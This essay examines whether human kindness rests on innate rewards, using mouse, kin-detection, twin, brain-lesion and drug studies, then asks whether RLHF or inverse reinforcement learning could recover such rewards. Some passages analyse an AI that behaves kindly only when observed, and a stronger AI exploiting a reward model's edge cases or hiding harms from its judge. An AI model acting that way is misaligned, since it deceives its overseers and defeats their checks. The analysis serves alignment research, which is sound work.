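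An unconscious mouse doesn't struggle or cry out, so the bystander can't be acting just to stop those signs of distress. The bystander also gets little ordinary social contact from an unresponsive companion, though it might still be trying to provoke a response. In *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, a commentary on the Science study, Arakawa (2025) asks whether the mice intend to revive their companions and warns against reading human motives into their behavior.

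A mouse that licks and pulls at an unconscious companion may benefit it without having a motive to help. Natural selection could have favoured an innate tendency to do this because it sometimes woke a relative, even if the mouse had no idea that it would. Such a reflex would need very little code. The mouse would have a motive to help only if it found its companion's recovery rewarding and learned new ways to bring it about. Stopping when its actions had no effect, or learning an unfamiliar action that worked, would be better evidence of a motive than the licking itself.

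### From mouse circuits to human reward

Wu and colleagues identified cells that make a mouse groom pups, but triggering this grooming doesn't show that the mouse values a pup's comfort. The rats learned a new action that benefited another animal, but the learning alone doesn't identify the circuit that rewarded it. A stronger experiment would find cells that respond when a companion's situation improves, then test whether their activity can reinforce a new behavior.

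Liu and colleagues came closest with their chamber tests, but the reunion neurons they studied are probably not the general person signal in Byrnes's theory. That signal should respond to any member of the species, but these neurons responded much more to a familiar companion than to an unfamiliar female or a pup, and they also responded to cloth.

Differences in the senses involved also make these results hard to apply to people. Chemical signals detected by the vomeronasal organ help determine whether a male mouse attacks a pup, but this organ probably doesn't work in humans. Touch matters to human babies as well as to mice, but an adult can feel less lonely after a phone call. The mice behind the perforated divider could hear and smell their sisters, but this did not reduce their need for contact. They may have learned to associate those sounds and smells with touch, then unlearned the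 association over three days in which no touch followed. Testing mice in the first few minutes of separation, before they could unlearn the association, would better show whether a learned cue can satisfy an innate social need.

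## How far human kindness depends on innate reward

Byrnes thinks that a newborn with different innate rewards would become a very different adult, while Noosphere89 thinks that people learn most of their social motives. A decisive test would change the rewards and keep the upbringing the same, or the reverse, and few human studies come close to that. Researchers can't switch cells on and off in a healthy child to see what kind of adult results, so they have to use existing differences between families, genes, and brains altered by injury or drugs.

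### A rule for recognising brothers and sisters

The rule behind affection between siblings may be simple enough to write down. Genes that make an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same genes. Genes that discourage mating with close relatives can spread because such matings produce less healthy offspring. In both cases the animal has to identify its relatives, but it can't observe relatedness directly.

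Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that a child couldn't learn which clues to kinship to trust, because checking a clue would require already knowing who its relatives were. They conclude that evolution must have specified the clues, and propose two. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, which for most of human history meant that the baby was your brother or sister. The other is the number of years you live with someone before adulthood, which younger siblings have to rely on because they can't have seen their older siblings as newborns. On this theory, the brain combines the clues into a single estimate of relatedness, which affects how much you help the person and how disgusting you find the idea of sex with them.

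Lieberman and her colleagues tested the theory with surveys of more than 600 people. In one survey, 154 people aged 16 to 21 answered questions about 287 siblings, including how many favours they had done for each in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. In other surveys, people ranked sibling incest among 19 wrongs, or rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the number of years the siblings had lived together.

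| Measure | Newborn clue absent | Newborn clue present |
|---|---|---|
| Help for the sibling | 0.41 (185 cases) | 0.05 (102) |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47) | −0.01 (27) |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 (114) | −0.10 (129) |
| Disgust, rated by men | 0.24 (156) | −0.18 (90) |

Years together mattered only when the newborn clue was absent. When it was present, people were very willing to help however long they had lived with the sibling. Without it, 14 to 18 years of living together had about the same effect. A rough program would be:

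```
if saw_my_mother_care_for_newborn(person):
    kinship = 1
else:
    kinship = min(years_together_before_18(person) / 16, 1)
increase(willingness_to_help(person), kinship)
increase(disgust_at_sex_with(person), kinship)
```

A baby sister scores 1 almost at once. A stepbrother who moves in when you are ten reaches only 8/16, or 0.5, by the time you are 18.

Years together predicted most of the answers better than people's conscious beliefs about relatedness did, even for step-siblings and adoptive siblings. The rule therefore doesn't seem to depend on the learned concept "brother", which the genome couldn't locate in the brain. It needs only a way to recognise your mother, a newborn and a familiar person. Turner accepted that the genome could use a rough stand-in like this.

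The evidence is correlational and comes from participants' own reports. Lieberman and colleagues counted the newborn clue as present if someone had lived with a sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother. Among the 128 pairs in which an older sibling reported on a younger one, only about a fifth lacked the clue. Parents also ask older children who live with a baby from birth to help care for it, so a habit of helping could explain part of the result.

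Stable families might also produce both long periods together and more generous children. Lieberman and her colleagues have good evidence against this, since years with a sibling didn't predict generosity to anyone else. They also found that moral opposition to incest increased with years spent with an opposite-sex sibling but not with a same-sex one, as their theory predicts. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports a smaller study in which time with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust and moral judgement, and time with an opposite-sex sibling did not.

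The line about years together may also be too simple. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that among men without the newborn clue, those within about three years of their sister's age had a stronger aversion to sibling incest. This suggests that early childhood counts for more than later years, but Lieberman and her colleagues found that the total number of years mattered more than the age at which living together began. The brain may also use facial resemblance as a clue. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* concludes that living together has more influence than genetic relatedness, but it also cites experiments in which people were more benevolent towards faces that resembled their own. Each of these corrections would add a line or two to the program.

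Some older evidence better separates innate feelings from culture. Anthropologists studied unrelated children who grew up together, either in communal nurseries or because their families had chosen them as future spouses. These pairs were less likely to marry, or had fewer children and more divorce and infidelity when they did. The families who arranged marriages wanted them to succeed, so the adults' wishes can't easily explain the lack of attraction. But marriage records measure desire only indirectly, and a couple may resent an arranged marriage for other reasons. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that people's objections to inbreeding closely match what evolutionary theory predicts, but it acknowledges that its data can't show whether cultural norms produce the pattern.

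When UC Santa Barbara announced the 2007 study, it said these feelings do not result primarily from socialisation by parents or peers. The evidence for this is fairly good for sexual aversion but weaker for helping, because parents everywhere tell children to be nice to their siblings.

The surveys also measured favours and opinions, not reward, so the estimate of kinship might make a sibling's happiness more rewarding, perhaps by increasing the `bond` variable in the compassion program, or it might affect decisions in some other way. If the theory is right, though, the innate rule is the same in everyone, and childhood determines which people it applies to. A boy adopted at birth would come to love the family that raised him without any change to the program.

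### Infants and helpful strangers

Most of the kindness people admire goes beyond the family. Babies could provide evidence of an innate basis for it, because adults have had little time to teach them morality. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues reported that infants preferred a character that had helped another character to one that had hindered it. Many psychologists took this as a sign that people judge others morally before they can speak. ManyBabies 4, a large replication attempt by many laboratories, did not find the preference.

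The failed replication removes some of the most direct evidence for innate moral evaluation and leaves less reason to include a line in the program that rewards the sight of one stranger helping another. But it isn't evidence against simpler social rewards, because a baby could enjoy smiles and touch without having any opinion about how two strangers treat each other. The babies may also have failed to follow the story.

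Even if babies' preference for helpers had been reliable, it wouldn't have shown whether the preference came from innate reward or from experience. Adults help a baby many times a day, so a baby several months old could have learned to like anyone who behaves helpfully. Liking a helper is also different from wanting to help, since even a selfish person has good reason to prefer generous company.

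Carruthers uses "innate" to mean unlearned, and bases his case for innate knowledge on a combination of three kinds of evidence. The trait should be one natural selection would have favoured, it should appear in people everywhere, and it should appear early, before there has been much chance to learn it. Early appearance isn't essential, because some unlearned traits may develop later as the brain matures. An innate reward for helping could first appear at age three, or at puberty, but by then a child has learned so much that researchers would find it hard to tell whether the motive was innate.

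### Genes and differences in callousness

Adults differ enormously in how much they care about others. If their innate rewards explain the differences, then a change in those rewards can change how kind someone becomes. The usual evidence comes from twins. Identical twins have nearly all their genes in common, and fraternal twins have about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, a simple estimate of heritability is

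h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal),

where each r is the correlation between twins on some trait. If the correlations were 0.65 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.5.

Researchers have used this method to study callous-unemotional traits in children, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. Heritability can show that genetic differences contribute to differences in callousness, but not that they do so through the reward system. In the compassion program, for instance, a close friend's pain gave a reward of about −0.50, the product of a bond of 0.9, stakes of 0.7 and a feeling of −0.8. Here are three ways in which a gene could reduce that response to about −0.13:

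- It could weaken the innate alarm that sets the stakes, lowering them from 0.7 to 0.175.
- It could impair the learned ability to read faces, so that the child sees the friend's feeling as −0.2 instead of −0.8.
- It could make the child notice the friend only a quarter of the time, which would reduce the average response by the same amount.

Of the three cases, only the change in the stakes is clearly a difference in innate reward, but a twin study would find the same heritability in all three. Genes can also act through other people. If a difficult baby provokes harsh treatment, and that treatment makes the child callous, a twin study would attribute the callousness to genes even though experience is part of the cause.

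Research on psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness and a lack of remorse, offers a clue about which of these explanations is right. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, describe research in which psychopathic offenders showed empathy only when someone encouraged them to. This suggests that at least some of their machinery for empathy was intact but normally unused. In Byrnes's theory, people can avoid the discomfort of another's pain by paying attention to something else, so a lack of attention might be enough to produce callous behaviour. But the offenders may have been inattentive because they found other people's feelings unrewarding.

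Cause and effect are also hard to separate in brain scans. People with psychopathic traits tend to have a smaller ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region that helps people decide what is worth doing. Theirs also responds less when they see frightened faces. But participants in these studies have usually had their traits for years, and years of ignoring other people's fear could itself change how the cortex responds to it.

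People who give a kidney to a stranger are at the opposite extreme. In 2014, Abigail Marsh and her colleagues reported that these donors differ from other people in their brains and behaviour. The donors had given a kidney, whereas Lieberman's participants only had to say that they would give one to a sibling. But the donors were studied as adults, after they had made this unusual choice. Comparing them with other adults can't show whether innate reward, upbringing or moral conviction led to the choice, or whether the brain differences existed in childhood.

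### When brain damage reduces the will to help

Brain injuries are better evidence of cause, because the damage comes before the change in behaviour. Scheffer and her colleagues retell the case of a patient known as EVR, a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. After surgeons removed a tumour that had damaged the lower and inner parts of his frontal lobes, his personality changed profoundly and he lost his respect for social conventions. We can't tell from one case which part of the damage mattered, or whether he had become less willing to help others in particular or was making worse decisions in general.

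Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, studied 25 patients with damage to the vmPFC, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Each participant repeatedly chose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handgrip for two to ten credits. The squeeze had to reach 30% to 70% of the participant's maximum strength. The credits became real money, which went to the participant on half the trials and to an anonymous person they had briefly met on the other half.

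When the money was for the other person, the vmPFC patients earned 27% less than healthy people and 24% less than patients with other injuries, but they earned about as much as either group when it was for themselves. They also squeezed less hard for the other person, even after agreeing to make the effort. Their attempts succeeded 95% of the time when the money was for themselves and 87% when it was for someone else, while healthy people succeeded about 97% of the time in both cases. Since the patients could do the work for themselves, weakness or confusion can't explain why they did less of it for others.

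Lockwood and her colleagues described the choices with a formula in which effort reduces the value of a reward. Its general form is

value = R − K × E²,

where R is the reward, E is the effort, and K measures how much the effort puts someone off. Suppose an offer has a reward of 6 and an effort of 4. With K = 0.2, its value is 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, which is better than resting for 1. With K = 0.4, its value is −0.4, and the person should rest. The vmPFC patients' K for helping someone else was about twice that of patients with other injuries, while their K for helping themselves was almost the same. Everyone, including the healthy participants, had a higher K when working for someone else.

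The effect also depended on where in the vmPFC the damage was. Patients with injuries near the midline were less willing to work for others and more willing to work for themselves. Injuries further to the side had the reverse effect, compared with damage elsewhere in the vmPFC. The area therefore can't contain a single mechanism for kindness that any injury weakens. These comparisons divided an already small group of patients, so the exact boundaries are less certain than the overall result.

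The vmPFC is part of the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem. The patients had grown up with the usual innate rewards, yet they became less willing to help after their vmPFC was injured. An adult's kindness therefore can't depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem alone. Innate reward could still be important, because Byrnes expects the learner to store what the rewards have taught it. Similarly, AlphaZero would play badly if someone erased its network, even though its reward function would be unchanged.

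Another experiment suggests that "a lack of empathy" is too broad a description of what the patients have lost. Scheffer and colleagues gave 13 vmPFC patients 40 choices between focusing on the feelings of a refugee child in a photograph and describing the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other injuries and 37% for healthy people. In a second version, where one option was to consider another person's reaction to a picture, all three groups chose that option about a third of the time.

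With so few participants, the experiment could have missed all but fairly large differences. Both results could also be right. Thinking about a child's feelings takes a few seconds and helps nobody, whereas squeezing hard is unpleasant and earns money for someone. A person might be willing to consider another's feelings without being moved to do anything about them. In an earlier experiment that Scheffer and her colleagues describe, participants overheard someone talk about a personal tragedy and then played a game with money. Most people gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but vmPFC patients did not.

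### Drugs and electrodes

A drug or an electrode can change the reward system of an adult whose upbringing is already complete, so it might provide the missing test. Chen and Macosko list extreme generosity among the effects of stimulating the human hypothalamus or midbrain, but the source they cite for it is about a drug treatment.

*Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* (Amstutz, Michelis and colleagues, 2021) describes three men with Parkinson's disease who gave away far more than they could afford while taking drugs that imitate dopamine. One supported three asylum seekers, took one into his home and overdrew his bank accounts. Another, a taxi driver, gave free rides and lent his passengers thousands of Swiss francs. The third gave his massage therapist about 2.9 million francs over four years. All three described feeling sorry for the people they helped, and some also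 found it impossible to refuse. In the first two men, the generosity faded after doctors reduced or replaced the drug. In the third, it continued for five months after he stopped taking the drug. He received deep-brain stimulation only after he had given the money away.

These cases show that a chemical change can make an adult more generous without any new moral education. They don't isolate a reward for kindness, because the drugs changed much else. All three men had elevated moods, and all had a stronger sex drive. The taxi driver also lost more than 27,000 francs on the stock market. The drug may have made them less sensitive to costs in general, an explanation that *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* also suggests. Suppose someone decides whether to give by calculating

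compassion − g × cost,

where g is their sensitivity to costs. If compassion is 0.4 and the cost is 0.6, the result is −0.2 when g is 1, so they keep the money. If a drug lowers g to 0.5, the result is +0.1 and they give it away, although they feel no more compassion than before. The same change would make gambling more attractive.

The review describes another patient who, after he started taking ropinirole, was arrested for maiming and killing dozens of cats. He stopped harming cats when he came off the drug. Two of the three generous men had also been taking ropinirole. A drug that can precede both extreme generosity and extreme cruelty probably doesn't act specifically on an innate reward for kindness.

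Experiments with healthy volunteers are no clearer. Amstutz and colleagues describe one in which women who took a single dose of pramipexole, which imitates dopamine, shared less money with people close to them but more with strangers. In another, a drug that blocks dopamine made women less generous to people close to them and men more generous. A third drug, which raises dopamine, made people divide money more equally without changing the total they shared. The drugs and doses differed, and a single dose may not have the same effects as years of treatment.

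An electrode acts on a much smaller area than a drug. *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022) describes one patient who had electrodes in 170 brain regions. A current near the ventromedial hypothalamus made the patient feel profound shame, sadness and fear. The researchers checked this by varying the strength of the current and by using sham stimulation, which delivers no current.

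If a current in the hypothalamus can produce shame, then an area that Byrnes considers innate can affect a feeling about what other people think, which fits his theory. But Barrett could reply that the current caused only a strong unpleasant feeling, which the patient interpreted as shame using learned concepts. The signal also spread to the amygdala, the vmPFC and other areas, so the hypothalamus may not have produced the shame by itself. Stimulating a similar area in animals causes attacks, but this patient felt no anger, which is another reason to be cautious about applying findings about rodent circuits to people.

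### What upbringing can and cannot change

Researchers who study upbringing try to measure how much kindness changes when experience differs but innate reward does not. But the effect of an upbringing may depend on the child's genes. Amstutz and her colleagues describe two studies of a gene for a dopamine receptor. Children who had a secure attachment to their parents behaved more kindly, but only if they carried a version of the gene that makes the receptor less responsive.

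A simple example shows why this makes it hard to say how much of kindness is innate:

| | Insecure attachment | Secure attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers of the gene version | 4 | 8 |
| Other children | 6 | 6 |

If half of each group has a secure attachment, carriers and non-carriers both average 6 for kindness, so a researcher who ignored upbringing would conclude that the gene had no effect. A researcher who ignored genes would find that secure attachment adds 2 points, when it adds 4 for carriers and none for non-carriers. No single percentage describes the contribution of genes or upbringing in this example.

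Findings about single genes and behaviour have often failed to replicate in larger studies, so the real result may not be reliable. Even if it is, the receptor probably affects how strongly the brain responds to many kinds of reward. A difference in the receptor would then be a difference in the learner as much as in the reward function.

A randomised experiment can separate the effects of upbringing and genes much better than an observational study. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned young children in Romanian institutions to either foster care or care as usual. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar in their genes, and therefore in their innate rewards. If the groups later differ in how they treat others, the difference is probably due to the care they received.

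Such a difference would show that innate rewards are not enough without people to trigger them, but not that upbringing produces kindness on its own. All the children presumably had the usual human rewards, but those in institutions had no one who regularly smiled at them, comforted them or approved of what they did.

In experiments where people divide money with a stranger, average offers also differ between societies. Genetic differences probably don't explain most of this variation, so experience must considerably affect how much people give and to whom. But a shared innate reward for approval would also lead to different behaviour where people approve of different things, just as the drive for status that Millidge describes can lead one person to become a monk and another a banker.

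Cultural variation is therefore evidence against a fixed innate level of generosity, but not against the innate rewards that Byrnes proposes. His theory would be less plausible if children could learn to be indifferent to approval, or to the suffering of people they love, as easily as they learn a different rule about sharing.

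## Whether human feedback could recover the innate reward function

Surveys, brain scans and injuries haven't shown exactly which innate rewards make people kind. A developer might try to get around this by collecting people's judgements and training a network to infer the reward function from them. Noosphere89 proposed something similar when Byrnes asked which reward function a brain-like AI should have, and companies already train reward models on human judgements for RLHF. A developer could use such a model to estimate people's judgements, the values behind them, or the innate rewards that helped form those values.

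### Judgements, values and innate rewards

Suppose someone compares two answers about whether to try an addictive drug and prefers the one that advises against it. The value behind this judgement may be a wish for people to stay healthy and in control of their lives. But as Byrnes points out, the person's innate reward function would probably score the drug highly. An AI that treated the judgement as a direct report of innate reward would wrongly infer that the drug's innate reward is negative.

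Raters' judgements can also conflict with their values. A rater who cares about truth may still prefer a confident false answer because checking it would take too long. A developer who wants to recover the rater's values has to correct for ignorance, haste and a liking for flattery. Recovering the innate rewards also requires working out what decades of learning added to them.

Some developers need only part of this. Judgements may be enough for a chatbot that answers familiar questions, but an AI that acts in situations no rater foresaw needs something closer to values. Innate rewards matter most to developers who want an AI to form values much as a child does, which is what Pope proposes.

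### What a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model predicts people's choices from the difference between its scores, r:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

For each comparison, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the model scores the rejected output higher. If people choose A over B 88% of the time, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If they choose A 73% of the time, the best gap is about 1.

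The scores therefore summarise how often people choose each output, and the formula has no term for their reasons. If raters prefer long answers because they take length as a sign of care, a model that fits their choices well will score longer answers higher. Averaging over many comparisons reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of mistakes that most raters share. A reward model trained this way learns to predict people's judgements, so it recovers their values only as far as those judgements express them.

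Even the size of the gap between two scores is ambiguous. Many versions of the formula multiply the scores by a number, β, that represents how reliably someone chooses the better option. A gap of 2 with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 20 with β = 0.1, so a careful person with a mild preference can make the same choices as a careless person with a strong one.

### The same ratings from different motives

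In a hypothetical example, Ruth finds other people's relief rewarding, and Omar finds their approval rewarding. These correspond roughly to Byrnes's Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. When others are watching, each gets 3 points of reward from helping a stranger and loses 1 point to the effort. Both therefore value helping 2 points more than not helping, and each helps with probability 0.88.

| | Ruth's net reward | Ruth's chance of helping | Omar's net reward | Omar's chance of helping |
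|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others are watching | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Nobody will ever know | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 |

A million more comparisons of how people help in public would not distinguish Ruth's reward function from Omar's. An AI with Omar's reward function would look as kind as one with Ruth's until it could act without being observed.

Researchers could watch what Ruth and Omar do when they think nobody will find out. But the table assumes that people act directly on their innate rewards, and a real Omar might have learned as a child to help in secret too. His private choices would then match Ruth's, even though the reward behind them was different.

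Asking Omar for a rating could produce a third result. If a company asked him whether an AI should help a stranger in secret, he would probably say yes, because he knows the moral rule and knows that someone will read his answer. His answer would be a poor guide to his innate reward but a better guide to how an AI should behave, so failing to recover the innate reward function is not always a loss.

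### What different kinds of data can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do rather than from their ratings. Ng and Russell (2000) describe its central difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they call degeneracy. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good and is therefore consistent with anything a person does. They suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero function, but there is no reason to expect the rewards that evolved to meet this criterion.

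*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which differences between reward functions several kinds of data cannot reveal. It assumes unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the formula predicts, so its results are limits on what even an ideal method could learn.

For comparisons between complete episodes, one hidden difference is potential shaping, a change to the reward function of the form

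R′ = R + γΦ(after) − Φ(before).

Here Φ assigns a credit to each situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a student takes a three-year degree, and ignore γ for simplicity. One reward function gives her 9 points when she graduates and nothing before. Another gives her 3 points a year, but takes them back if she drops out.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
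|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for graduating | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Reward for progress | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Reward for graduating, if she leaves after a year | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Reward for progress, if she leaves after a year | 3 − 3 | – | – | 0 |

The totals are always equal, because each credit cancels out by the end, so someone who compared whole student careers could never tell which function was used. Potential shaping also leaves the best plan unchanged, so the ambiguity is harmless if a developer only wants an AI to find that plan. It matters more to someone who wants to know which reward function evolved. A brain that rewards each step towards food contains different code from one that rewards only eating, and the first may learn much faster.

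Comparisons also give no information about the reward for situations that can't arise in the environment where people make the comparisons. This is the closest formal match to the case of Ruth and Omar. If every episode takes place in front of an observer, the comparisons fit any reward for helping in secret.

Comparisons of shorter fragments are more informative. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compared fragments as short as a single step, potential shaping would no longer be hidden, and only the rewards for impossible steps would remain unknown. But a person judging one year of a degree will probably think about where it leads. Their answer would then include learned expectations, which the formula would count as reward.

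Some inconsistency in people's choices helps in recovering the reward function. If a rater prefers help to no help 88% of the time, that frequency shows how much better help is, whereas the choices of a rater who never made a mistake would show only that it is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on people making exactly the kind of errors that the formula assumes.

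Different reward functions can also lead to the same observed choices, because choices depend on the average reward that someone expects. Suppose that attempts to help a stranger succeed half the time. One person gets 4 points if the stranger recovers and none otherwise, and another gets 2 points just for trying. Both expect 2 points per attempt, so they make the same choices. If help always failed, the first would stop and the second would carry on. In that case, an AI that had learned the second reward function would keep trying to help without benefiting anyone.

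Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. When a reward function is inferred from choices in one environment, the data can leave it essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment works differently. Comparisons of finished episodes would distinguish the two helpers, because people could say whether they prefer a successful attempt to a failed one.

Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each provides information the other lacks. In a single environment, though, most of the sources that Skalse and colleagues examined lack similar information. Data from several environments look more promising. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) addresses the problem with demonstrations from sufficiently different environments, or from people who discount the future at two different rates. A private room and a crowded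 street could be two such environments for Ruth and Omar.

### Preferences and irrationality

These results assume that researchers know how a person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if they don't. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Together these produce a policy, π, the full pattern of what the person does:

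π = p(R).

An observer who sees only a person's policy π can attribute any reward function to them, because there is always some planner that would produce π from it. For example, a woman who spends every weekend caring for a sick neighbour might plan sensibly and want the neighbour to recover. She might instead have no preferences and act from fixed habits. Or she might want the neighbour to suffer, but always do the opposite of what would achieve it.

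The last two explanations sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a scientist couldn't reject them in the usual way, by preferring the simplest theory. A programmer can turn the sensible explanation into the perverse one by reversing the sign of the reward and then having the planner reverse it back. This adds very little code, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The explanation from fixed habits may be simpler than either, since it only has to describe what she does.

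A realistic account needs much more detail about a person's mistakes. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so whether a choice counts as a preference or a mistake depends partly on who is judging it.

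More observation can't solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person will do in every situation. They conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They don't consider the problem hopeless, since people routinely agree about one another's preferences and must therefore share such assumptions.

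The preference formula used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that people tend to choose what they value. This rules out the interpretation that people value the opposite of what they choose. RLHF therefore avoids the worst ambiguity in inferring values from choices, but it depends on whether its assumption about people is accurate enough.

It is certainly not exact. Suppose someone promises to help a friend move house next month. The work has a reward of −5 points for her, and the friend's gratitude a day later has a reward of 8. Many psychologists think people discount a reward by dividing it by 1 + D, or something similar, where D is the delay in days. Thirty days ahead, the plan is worth −5/31 + 8/32, or about +0.09, so she promises. On the day itself it is worth −5 + 8/2 = −1, so she cancels.

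Standard methods assume that people discount future rewards by a fixed percentage per day, which would never lead her to change her mind in this way. An AI using such a method might conclude that she had lied or stopped caring about her friend, although her rewards never changed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect a model of human behaviour without any such errors. They argue that the important question is whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function or whether a slight error can ruin the result. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better psychological models of human mistakes could therefore make inferred rewards more reliable, though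 not necessarily certain.

### Whether a short program is easier to infer

Noosphere89 expects an AI to learn a simple reward function early in training. The number of human comparisons needed wouldn't be a serious obstacle. A 300-line program contains about 18,000 bits, at about 60 bits a line. A choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so about 18,000 ideally informative comparisons could in principle identify the program. That is not far above Byrnes's rough estimate that RLHF adds 10,000 bits to a language model.

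But judgements, like values, also depend on the learning algorithm and on all of the person's experiences. Someone who absorbed only 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day would take in about 4 billion bits over 20 years, more than 200,000 times as many as the program contains. Nobody has a record of those experiences or an accurate model of the learner. A reward model's training doesn't require it to separate these influences, and it can predict someone's judgements without doing so.

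AlphaZero shows how learning can make a reward hard to infer from behavior. Someone watching the finished program would easily guess that it was trying to win. Early in training, its value estimates depended mostly on the number of pieces on each side, so an observer might have concluded that it was rewarded for capturing pieces. The actual reward was the same short rule throughout. An adult who values money, tidiness or a football club may be more like the half-trained network, because their learned values are several steps away from any innate reward.

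Researchers could reduce the problem by studying many people. Everyone's life is different, so whatever their judgements have in common might come from shared innate rewards. But people also share many experiences. Nearly every child depends on adults, learns a language and gets into trouble for hitting someone. If all adults dislike cruelty, researchers can't tell from those judgements alone whether the dislike comes from genes or from these shared experiences.

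A more direct method would be to write several candidate programs, give each to a simulated learner with a simulated childhood, and see which produced adults with humanlike judgements. This would test whether the program causes those values. If the innate program is short, there would be fewer candidates to try. But if the simulated learner differed from a brain, researchers might reject the right program or choose one that worked only because its errors cancelled the learner's.

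### The case for learned reward models

Optimists can answer that nobody needs to recover the innate program. If a reward model captures what people value, it doesn't matter how they came to value it.

Millidge gives several reasons to think this is feasible. A reward model is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. A single layer has to learn only one weight for each number in the large model's representation of a situation. Millidge takes this as evidence that human values are easy to learn once a system understands the world. People also discuss right and wrong constantly, so text contains plenty of examples. He thinks language models' moral judgements are not obviously worse than people's.

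The small layer works because the large model beneath it has already learned what promises, injuries and insults are, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. It does show that an engineer can connect a reward directly to learned concepts, which the genome can't do.

Millidge also argues that judging is easier than doing. Checking a mathematical proof is generally easier than finding one, and most people can recognise a well-run hospital, though few could run one. He adds that young children know what they want long before they can get it. If this pattern holds for AI, a reward model should be able to identify good outcomes before the AI it trains can cause very bad ones.

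Judging is harder, however, when someone is trying to deceive the judge. A patient can tell that a treatment has stopped the pain, but not that the doctor has hidden a dangerous side effect. The comparison with proofs also assumes that the judge can inspect every step, which is not true of an AI's plans.

Subtracting a reward model's uncertainty from its estimates can help by making an AI more cautious about unfamiliar outcomes. Suppose the model estimates that a strange plan is worth 8 points, give or take 5, and that an ordinary plan is worth 6, give or take 1. The adjusted scores are 3 and 5, so the AI chooses the ordinary plan. Millidge considers this caution sensible for values, since nobody wants a powerful AI to experiment with them. It doesn't help when the model gives a wrong estimate with low uncertainty, which can happen especially when an output resembles its training examples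 only on the surface.

### How a stronger AI could exploit a reward model

In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a learned reward function would be disastrous in a brain-like AGI. The AGI would search for and relentlessly pursue edge cases, which are unusual situations that score highly although no one would want them. Today's language models also find edge cases when they optimise too hard for a reward model's score, but he says the results tend to be silly, such as the same word repeated many times. He expects a better planner to find edge cases that require foresight and power.

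Better search makes this problem worse. Suppose that one in 10,000 possible outputs is worthless but the reward model scores it 10, while no good output scores above 8. An AI that considers ten random outputs and picks the highest-scoring one has about a 0.1% chance of choosing a worthless one. If it considers 100,000, the chance is over 99.99%, even though the reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

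Developers limit the problem by penalising the AI for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the worthless output is 5 units away from what the AI used to do and the good one is 1 unit away, a penalty of 1 point per unit changes their scores from 10 and 8 to 5 and 7, so the good one scores higher. With a penalty of 0.2, the scores are 9 and 7.8, and the worthless output still scores higher. A strong penalty is safer but discourages good new ideas, which are what people would want from a very capable AI. Developers could also collect new judgements on the outputs the AI finds and retrain the reward model. This corrects mistakes that raters can recognise, provided the AI's first mistake isn't irreversible.

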